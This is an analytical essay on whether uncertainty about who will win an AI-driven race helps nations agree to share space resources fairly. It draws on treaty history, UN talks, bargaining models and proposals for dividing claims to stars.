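The 1994 revision of the seabed mining rules fits the veil-of-ignorance argument less well. Metal prices had fallen, and commercial mining was no longer expected before the next century. Governments agreed to drop the production limits and compulsory technology transfers, and they guaranteed the largest economy a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. The General Assembly adopted the changes by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, and Germany, Britain and Japan all joined the convention within a few years. Guessing which countries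 would lead in seabed mining was no harder than in 1982, but the expected value of the mining had fallen. This suggests that governments agreed partly because they cared less about the seabed, and not because they wanted insurance against losing it. Developing countries accepted weaker terms because an Authority without the industrial countries would have had little money and few miners.

The United States signed the revision, but the Senate never approved it. In April 2025, when seabed metals again seemed valuable, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the country's own 1980 law rather than the shared rules.

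### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 should have been easier to negotiate, since nobody could mine the Moon or expected to soon. Argentina proposed in 1970 that the Moon's natural resources should belong to all mankind. The Soviet Union offered a draft without such a rule in 1971 and resisted the phrase "common heritage" for most of the decade. In December 1979, the General Assembly adopted a text that included the phrase, without a vote.

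Delegates could agree on the text because they put off deciding how to divide the benefits. The parties undertake to set up an international regime for lunar resources when exploitation is about to become feasible. That regime should share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploring the Moon, but the agreement doesn't say how much either group should receive. According to the timing argument, this delay is a mistake, because the parties would start bargaining over shares just as it became clear who could mine.

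Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union joined the Moon Agreement. In the United States, a group of space enthusiasts called the L5 Society campaigned against it, arguing that it would discourage private companies from investing in space. Haqq-Misra counts 17 parties to the agreement, none able to launch spacecraft, and reports that most scholars consider it a failure, partly because it would have required spacefaring states to redistribute their gains. According to Freeman, the Trump administration explicitly rejected the agreement in 2020.

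One country, Saudi Arabia, has left the Moon Agreement. It gave notice of its withdrawal six months after signing the American-led Artemis Accords in July 2022. Signing had made it a partner of a country that might become able to mine the Moon, though it still couldn't do so by itself.

The superpowers' refusal is only partial evidence against the timing argument. Both knew they were far ahead of everyone else, so a treaty that gave benefits to more than 100 other countries would have required them to give something up without insuring them against anything. They were less sure how they would do against each other and could have tried to agree on a division between themselves, but they didn't. This suggests that uncertainty about a rival has little effect when the resources are decades out of reach.

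### Geostationary orbit

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot. This orbit, called the geostationary orbit, is well suited to communications. But satellites using the same frequencies interfere with one another if they are too close together, which limits the number of useful positions. In the 1970s the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, generally gave priority to whoever registered a satellite first.

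In December 1976 a group of equatorial countries met in Bogotá and claimed the parts of geostationary orbit above their territory. None of them could launch a satellite there, but each knew which part of the orbit was above it. Freeman reports that the claims won little support. She also cites the scholar Jason Beery, who argues that the space powers described space as a global commons partly to avoid negotiating with equatorial countries.

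Developing countries had more success when they asked the ITU to reserve room for them in the orbit. They feared it would be full by the time they could afford satellites. The United States and other countries with satellites preferred the existing system, which favoured them and which they considered more flexible. In 1988 an ITU conference adopted a plan that gives every member country at least one orbital position and 800 megahertz of radio spectrum to serve its own territory, whether or not it has a satellite.

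By then, everyone knew which countries led in satellites. The leaders shared anyway, for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty. The plan mainly covers frequency bands that few satellites were using, while the busiest bands stayed under the old system, so the leaders gave up little. Each ITU member also has one vote, and most members were developing countries. Perhaps most importantly, satellite operators need other countries to respect their frequencies, so a leader that ignored the ITU would have risked interference with its own satellites.

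The 1988 plan is therefore good evidence against the strong version of the timing argument, that a known winner won't share. It is weaker evidence about how a leader with a decisive strategic advantage would act, because that leader wouldn't need anyone's cooperation.

First-come registration doesn't always favour the most capable country, either. Around 1990 Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed 16 positions in the orbit. It had to give up many of them after other users objected, but kept some and rented them out. A first-come rule for space resources could produce similar paper claims unless it required claimants to use what they claimed.

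The dispute over the orbit continues. In April 2026 the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and China jointly called the orbit a limited resource in danger of saturation and asked for it to be open to all states "irrespective of their current technical capabilities" (United Nations transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). Britain's delegate had argued in 2022 that the UN's talks on space resources should concentrate on resources used where they are found and leave orbital positions to the ITU (UK Government, *UK Statement on Space Resources at the 61st Legal Sub-committee*).

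### The current UN talks

Those talks take place in a working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The group has existed since 2021 and is drafting principles for the use of space resources. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) analyses the written positions that states and observer organisations submitted, mostly in 2022 and 2023.

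They found that most non-Western states wanted safeguards against a first-come, first-served system. Russia went furthest, proposing that resources should keep an international status even after a miner has extracted and processed them. China asked for strong government supervision of private companies. Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Belgium and other Western countries preferred market mechanisms and legal certainty for investors. They suggested sharing benefits through access to information, joint ventures and perhaps an international fund with voluntary contributions from companies. Neither side wanted to freeze mining altogether.

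The two blocs are probably less clearly divided than this suggests, because Riordan and colleagues sorted the submissions into four existing scenarios devised by other researchers. Belgium, for example, appears among the supporters of market mechanisms, but it also warned that rules made by single countries or small groups of countries could deepen inequality.

Countries' ability to extract space resources still explains many of their positions. In April 2026, Iran pointed out that only a few countries have this ability, and asked for shared technology and eventually a binding treaty (statement on the website of Iran's Mission to the UN in Vienna). The Soviet Union opposed the common heritage principle for the Moon when it was one of two countries that could hope to mine there. Freeman notes that its collapse led to deep cuts in Russia's space budget. Russia now wants the benefits shared.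 Luxembourg has no rockets, but its ownership law is meant to attract mining companies, so it has a lot to gain from rules that suit them.

China's change of position is harder to explain. Freeman writes that China used to reject the idea that space is a global commons, which it saw as a cover for American dominance. Since 2020 it has adopted the idea, just as the United States was abandoning it. China became much more capable over the same period, so if capability alone determined positions, it should have moved the other way.

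The timing argument offers one explanation for China's support for sharing. A power with a real but smaller chance of winning has more to gain from insurance than one that is sure to lead or sure to fail, so this support is roughly what the two-power model predicts. Freeman's simpler explanation is that the change lets China pose as the defender of everyone's access to space and cast the United States as a selfish opponent. Supporting a general principle requires almost nothing of China, and it has not joined the Moon Agreement, which would require more.

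The American change is also smaller than it looks. Freeman writes that "global commons" can mean either a place that everyone is free to enter or a pool of resources that one user can deplete for the rest. American governments had mostly meant free entry, which they still want, and they had never agreed to share the proceeds.

Ari argues that when UN talks stall, the United States builds support for its preferred rules through national laws and the Artemis Accords, while China turns to projects such as its lunar station. These alternatives make each country less dependent on a compromise in the working group.

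The group's chair circulated a first draft in March 2025. By May, states broadly accepted benefit sharing in principle but disagreed about how it would work, according to the Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025). In October they were still divided over a sentence saying that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) discusses this sentence, which would do much to settle who may own what they mine.

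In April 2026 the chair reported that the group aimed to reach consensus by 2027 and would hold up to six more meetings before its next session, according to a second United Nations transcript. Such meetings can be short; one in September 2025 was a 90-minute video call, according to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. A cleaner draft came out around the first of the new meetings, on 24 September 2026. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, reports that the chair had selected, combined or removed many of the earlier alternatives. The draft principles would not be legally binding, and states could still change them before the next session in April 2027.

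The parent committee has been less successful. In June 2026 it failed to agree on the report of its annual session, which left it without an approved agenda for 2027 (Martinez, *COPUOS at a turning point*, 2026). Delegates couldn't agree on what to call poorer countries. The United States had rejected "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and China and several others objected. The committee has 110 members and decides everything by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Martinez says that as membership grows, the committee has to weaken its decisions to get them passed.

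None of the proposals that Riordan and colleagues describe would set anyone's percentage share. If the group succeeds in 2027, it will probably agree on general principles and leave shares for later, much as the Moon Agreement did. Such principles might help future negotiators, but they would not insure anyone against losing a race.

### Research on uncertainty and agreement

Political scientists such as Oran Young have proposed that uncertainty helps states agree. In *The Politics of International Regime Formation* (1989), Young applied Brennan and Buchanan's point about general and lasting rules to international agreements, arguing that such rules encourage governments to look for arrangements acceptable to everyone instead of fighting over fixed gains. His argument, like theirs, suits broad rules about conduct better than fixed percentages.

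Economists have examined the question with models of environmental agreements, in which each country would prefer that others pay to reduce pollution. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models three countries that look alike at first but later learn that some benefit more than others from cleaner air. The countries cooperate more if they negotiate before they learn this.

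To see why, suppose that three countries each choose an amount of effort q, which lowers their own payoff by q²/2. Each unit of effort by any country is worth 0.5 to one country, 1 to another and 1.5 to the third. Countries in the agreement choose the efforts that maximise their combined payoff, while any country outside it maximises only its own. The table shows each country's payoff once it knows its own benefit.

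| Benefit per unit of effort | All three cooperate | This country leaves and the other two cooperate | Nobody cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

The country with the smallest benefit does better by leaving. Once it has left, the middle country also does slightly better alone (2.5 instead of 2.4), so cooperation collapses and the average payoff is about 2.4. If the countries have to decide before they know which of them will have which benefit, each expects 4.5 whether all three cooperate or it leaves. Assuming that indifferent countries join, all three cooperate and the average payoff is 4.5.

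Unlike the surplus in the two-power model, this result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Uncertainty helps here because cooperation increases the total benefit and no country yet knows that it has a reason to stay out. A deal on space resources would work the same way only if it increased the total benefit, for example by preventing a war or a wasteful race. The result also assumes that countries can't leave after learning their benefits, but the Outer Space Treaty lets any party withdraw with a year's notice.

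Uncertainty can also make agreement harder. Kolstad (2007), in *Systematic Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, considered countries that are all unsure about the same thing, such as how much damage pollution does. This uncertainty reduced the number of countries in an agreement. Resolving it could make the agreement larger or smaller, depending on the costs and benefits.

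Finus and Pintassilgo (2013) helped reconcile these results in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements*. In their models, learning hurts cooperation mainly when countries learn how the benefits are distributed among them. It generally helps when they learn how large the benefits are for everyone. The example above behaves the same way. Suppose all three countries have the same benefit per unit, equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. If they learn which it is before choosing their efforts, the average payoff from cooperating rises from 4.5 to about 5.6, because they can work harder when effort is worth more.

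Finus and Pintassilgo also found that even learning who gains does less damage if countries can compensate one another. In the example, the country with the largest benefit could pay 3 units to the one with the smallest. All three would then do at least as well by cooperating as by leaving, even though they know their positions. Governments that can make such side payments therefore have less need of a veil.

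An experiment supports the idea that uncertainty about shared stakes is harmful. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), asked groups of ten people to contribute money to prevent a loss that would affect them all. Groups usually succeeded when they knew the total needed, but nearly always failed when they knew only the range it fell in.

These findings suggest that governments should learn as much as possible about what space resources such as sunlight or lunar ice are worth, and reach a deal before learning who will get them. This is difficult because the same events may reveal both, which is also the problem with getting officials to believe in the race.

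States also respond to uncertainty by making shorter commitments. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of treaties and found that governments facing more uncertainty were more likely to limit how long an agreement lasted. This goes against the hope that a veil of ignorance will lead states to accept permanent rules, though it fits Forethought's suggestion of commitments that expire after about 20 years.

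Research on constitutions is divided too. Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) treats a strong constitutional court as insurance for politicians who might lose an election. When South Korea's parties negotiated a new constitution in 1987, none could be confident of winning the presidency, and they created a powerful court. In Taiwan, where the ruling party expected to stay in office, the court was more constrained at first. *Behind a Veil of Ignorance?* (2015), a collection edited by Louis Imbeau and Steve Jacob, examines whether drafters who are unsure of their future power generally divide it more evenly. Case studies can't easily settle this, because drafters rarely record how likely they thought they were to win, and evenly matched parties may share power because neither can impose its will.

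The economist Stefan Voigt puts more weight on power. His *Explaining Constitutional Change* (1999) treats constitutional rules as the result of bargaining in which groups that grow stronger can demand better terms. The seabed convention's history fits this account better than the insurance theory, because its mining rules changed to suit the countries with the money and technology.

Ginsburg's cases also differ from a race into space because elections recur. A South Korean party that lost the presidency could hope to win it five years later, so every party had a continuing interest in protecting the losers. A power that had gained a decisive strategic advantage would no longer expect to need that protection.

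## Whether ignorance leads to fair shares

The timing argument concludes that ignorance leads to fair sharing, but in the two-power model it only makes both powers want a deal. At even odds, either power would accept just over 1% of the total rather than race, so ignorance doesn't determine how they would split the resources. It also gives neither power a reason to share with anyone else.

### How bargaining fixes the terms

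In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict which deal two rational bargainers will reach. Each side's gain from a deal is the utility it would get from that deal minus the utility it would get if talks failed. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains. Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions: no other possible deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off, identical bargainers gain equally, the choice of deal doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each side's utility, and removing deals the bargainers rejected doesn't change the result.

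In the two-power model, failed talks leave A with an expected utility of 4p and B with 4(1 − p). If A receives x of the 10,000 units, the Nash solution is the x that maximises

(log₁₀ x − 4p) × (log₁₀(10,000 − x) − 4(1 − p))

At even odds, each power gets half. As A's chance of winning rises, A has less to fear from failed talks and B has more, so the solution gives A a larger share. The table compares this share with the one A would get from an equal split of the surplus, and with the one someone behind a full veil of ignorance would choose for A.

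| A's chance of winning | Equal split of the surplus | Nash solution | Full veil of ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 51% | 59% | 50% |
| 80% | 58% | 78% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 88% | 50% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% | 50% |

The last column never changes because neither Harsanyi's chooser nor Rawls's needs to know who would have won the race. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being either power, and with logarithmic utility an equal split gives the highest average utility. Rawls's chooser looks only at the worse-off power, which also does best with an equal split.

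Real negotiators do care about that. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, Moorhouse expects threat points, meaning what each side gets without a deal, to shape the terms once parties learn their positions. But a rough idea of the odds is enough to give each side a threat point, so threat points shape the terms well before anyone knows who has won. If the United States has a 75% to 90% chance of winning, the Nash bargaining solution gives it 74% to 88% of everything. The deal would protect China from disaster, but it would divide resources roughly according to power.

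Even odds don't guarantee equal shares either. If A has linear utility and B has logarithmic utility, the Nash solution at even odds gives B only 14%. B is more afraid of losing, so it accepts a smaller share to avoid that risk.

Some plans assume that the country leading in AI will settle for a tie. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a plan for a joint slowdown. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by one of its contributors, explains that an enforced tie suits China because China is losing. By the same reasoning, an American government could ask for better terms than a tie.

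The plan's supplement on space governance also warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will compete for position during the intelligence explosion instead of cooperating to reduce its dangers. This incentive could be strong. Under the Nash solution, a power that raised its chance of winning from 50% to 60% before signing would gain about nine percentage points of everything beyond Earth. Rockets could strengthen a country's position even if nobody raced into space, and Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026) discusses how an American lead in launch could shape a grand bargain with China in that case. A formula that ignores strength, such as equal shares for every person, would remove the incentive, but a strong country has little reason to accept one.

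### People outside the deal

Moorhouse's general case for early deals is that they improve the prospects of everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. But a deal can easily hurt people who didn't sign it if it divides something they have a stake in.

Spain and Portugal divided the lands outside Christian rule between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, signed in June 1494, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first voyage. They had no maps of most of what they were dividing, and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia. The treaty drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands and gave Spain everything west of it and Portugal everything east.

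The speed of the agreement gives some support to the timing argument. Ignorance may have helped, since neither side knew which half was richer, but they set the terms by bargaining. The pope had drawn a line only 100 leagues out, and Portugal, the more experienced sea power, insisted on moving it west. The move later gave Portugal a claim to Brazil, while Spain found silver in Mexico and Peru. Historians still debate whether Portuguese sailors already suspected there was land on their side.

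The treaty did nothing for anyone else. The two crowns consulted none of the tens of millions of people living in the Americas. France, England and the Netherlands never accepted the division and took colonies of their own once they had the ships. If two powers excluded other countries from space, those countries might not be able to claim a share later, because a decisive strategic advantage could let the two powers stop everyone else from reaching space.

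Adding a third state to the model shows that a veto could protect outsiders. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning, while C has no chance and would end up with 1 unit. If A and B can sign without C, they have no reason to give it anything. If they need its consent, the three-party Nash solution gives C about 20% and the others about 40% each, even though everyone knows that C can't win. Votes at the ITU similarly helped developing countries win their reserved orbital positions.

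Most countries would have no veto under the AI Futures Project's plan. Astral Codex Ten describes them as observers with barely a vote, who would follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. The post calls this a "nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary. Countries relying on it would have little recourse if the two powers changed their minds.

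Citizens of the two powers might not do well either, because a treaty between states gives each share to a government. If one of those governments were an autocracy, the treaty could secure its rule over a large part of space for as long as the treaty lasted. Moorhouse argues that two political systems are still better than one, since people can compare them and the two can trade, but this helps someone much less if they can't leave the worse one. The AI nightwatchmen that Forethought proposes for every colony would stop it from creating suffering on an astronomical scale but otherwise let it govern itself.

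Future people can't negotiate, although nearly everyone who ever uses these resources will be born after the treaty. AI systems may be another unrepresented group. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists both the rights of digital beings and the allocation of space resources among the challenges that need new laws and institutions. If some AI systems turn out to have interests, they could make up most of the population in space, and an early treaty might treat them only as equipment. Someone behind a full veil would have to consider the possibility of being one of them, while an American or Chinese diplomat would not.

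### States, persons or wealth

Negotiators who want equal shares also have to decide whose shares should be equal. The next table uses rough mid-2020s figures for population and private wealth.

| Rule for dividing the total | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the two powers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Equal shares for UN member states | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Equal shares for people | 4% | 17% | 79% |
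| Shares in proportion to private wealth | About 35% | About 20% | About 45% |

Equal shares for every person on Earth would give the United States about 4% of space resources and China about 17%. With logarithmic utility, the United States would prefer its share to a race if its chance of winning was below about 65%, and China would prefer its share if its chance was below about 81%. At even odds, then, both would choose equal shares over a race. This supports the veil-of-ignorance argument, but it only shows that a fair deal is possible. Each power would do far better if the two split everything in half and left everyone else out. And if the United States had a 75% chance of winning, it would prefer a race to equal shares per person.

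Giving every state an equal share is simple and familiar to international organisations, but it is very unequal for people. Nauru has about 12,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, so each Nauruan's portion would be over 100,000 times as large as each Indian's. The Foresight Institute criticises the ITU's division of radio frequencies on these grounds, because small nations received far more bandwidth than they needed and could sell it. It raises the problem of "who counts as equal". In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier compares rules like those for deep-sea mining with the philosopher James Schwartz's proposal for state mining rights modelled on the ITU, and leans towards the deep-sea approach.

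Alaska already gives people equal claims on a small scale, by paying its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The Foresight Institute likes this system but warns that corruption or gaming could break it in some countries. Counting people could become much harder if they learn to copy themselves. Closing the register of claimants on a fixed date would exclude everyone born later, but keeping it open would reward whoever multiplied fastest. Counting all copies of a person as one would help, but someone would have to decide when a copy had become a different person.

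Claims could also follow existing wealth, most obviously through an auction. Moorhouse notes that in a fair auction, spending twice as much buys twice as many stars. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth, so if everyone bid the same fraction of what they had, that half would get about 2% of the stars. Alternatively, the United States could give each citizen an equal "star credit" to keep or sell. If a government gave such credits to everyone in the world, the poorest half would start with 50% of them, though they might soon sell them.

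The AI Futures Project's plan, in its epilogue and space supplement, would distribute claims to space resources broadly and let the owners trade them for assets on Earth. People who were rich before advanced AI could therefore buy up other people's galaxies and keep them permanently. Those who sold would still be rich by 2026 standards, and the plan treats the resulting inequality as a tolerable cost of an otherwise excellent future. The supplement does suggest a waiting period before anyone may sell, and it considers releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium.

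Critics reply that tradable claims would entrench inequality, as they did when Russians sold their privatisation vouchers. One critic would forbid owners to sell their claims, borrow against them or lease them out for very long periods. The critic also points out that if people expect their wealth just before advanced AI arrives to determine their share of the universe, they will take reckless risks to get rich before then and resist any safety measure that delays them. So claims based on wealth would encourage the same kind of competition for position as bargaining between states.

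The Russian precedent is good evidence that people sell for too little when they are poor and don't understand what they own, but weaker evidence that a ban on sales would be enough to protect them. Some of the greatest Russian fortunes came from a later scheme, in which the government pledged stakes in large companies to banks in return for loans, and the banks then acquired the stakes cheaply. A ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have stopped that. The ban would also have prevented some sensible trades, and a permanent ban on trading galaxies would prevent many more.

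How much this inequality matters depends on how people use their galaxies. If galaxies mainly provide luxuries, someone with one galaxy lacks little that someone with a thousand has. The critic instead expects people to use them to live more years, so that a thousand galaxies could sustain about a thousand times as much life as one. That would make unequal shares matter more, but it would also make a sharing deal less likely, because it gives the reason discussed earlier to doubt that parties will stay risk-averse.

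Others are less worried about private property. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) notes that Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. Instead, property rights and freedom of contract produced growth, democratic government helped steer industrial societies away from the worst outcomes, and wages are now far higher. This is a fair warning against assuming that inequality will keep growing forever. However, workers had bargaining power because factories needed them, and they would not have it in an economy that AI and robots could run by themselves.

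Today's claims also might not survive. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi lists conditions that must hold for present investors to end up owning galaxies, including that people keep control of their capital and that others respect private property indefinitely and at unlimited scale. The online essay *on owning galaxies* regards the idea that AI company shares will one day buy moons and galaxies as a failure of imagination. If these doubts are right, the value of a claim to a star depends on the force available to enforce it, whether its owner bought it or received it as an equal share.

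### Agreeing before knowing what to want

Parties who don't know their future position are also unlikely to know what they will come to value. Moorhouse distinguishes bad luck from bad judgement. Someone who insures a house that never burns down hasn't made a mistake. But someone might sell a claim to future resources, believing they could never want more than they have, and later realise how much good they could have done with it. Most people couldn't earn back the loss if AI did nearly all the work.

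Moorhouse suggests several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. One is to cap the share of their eventual claim that anyone can commit at, say, 10%. A cap like this would also suit the two powers. If they split 10% of the total equally and left the other 90% to whoever won, the winner would end up with 95% and the loser with 5%, the same terms that two overconfident rivals could accept. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, each power would value this deal at 2,179 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for an unrestricted race and 5,000 for an even split of everything. A deal covering only a tenth of the resources would therefore provide more than two fifths of the value of a complete one, though both powers would still be eager to win.

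Another safeguard is to void deals that turn out to have been unwise. Courts already release people from contracts signed under duress or by mistake, though not for poor judgement alone. Moorhouse would consider wider grounds, and suggests the parties could name a future AI model to decide whether their deal was badly conceived given what they could have known. This might work between two investors, but it is dangerous between two powers because the winner would have every reason to claim that a deal it now regrets was a mistake when it was made, and the commitment problem would return.

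The third is a test that lets people trade only if they understand what they are giving up. Societies already disagree about how strict such tests should be for euthanasia or organ donation, and a strict test would exclude many people who wanted to trade. Nobody could set such a test for a government. States have more often protected themselves by making agreements temporary or open to review. Moorhouse notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would be. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* gives the example of Intelsat, the international satellite communications organisation, which began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect after another four. Starting with interim agreements helped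 persuade countries other than the United States to join.

The AI Futures Project expects that advanced AI may have to work out exactly what the bans on torture and slavery in its supplement should cover. Such an AI might also help people decide what to do with the stars, which is a reason to wait for its advice before dividing them. The drawback of waiting is that the powers may by then know which of them has won. Moorhouse suggests that early deals could settle only who owns what and leave the uses open. That would still insure each power against losing and allow more time for reflection, but it would also postpone any protection for the people and AI systems living inside each share until the owners had less reason to make concessions.
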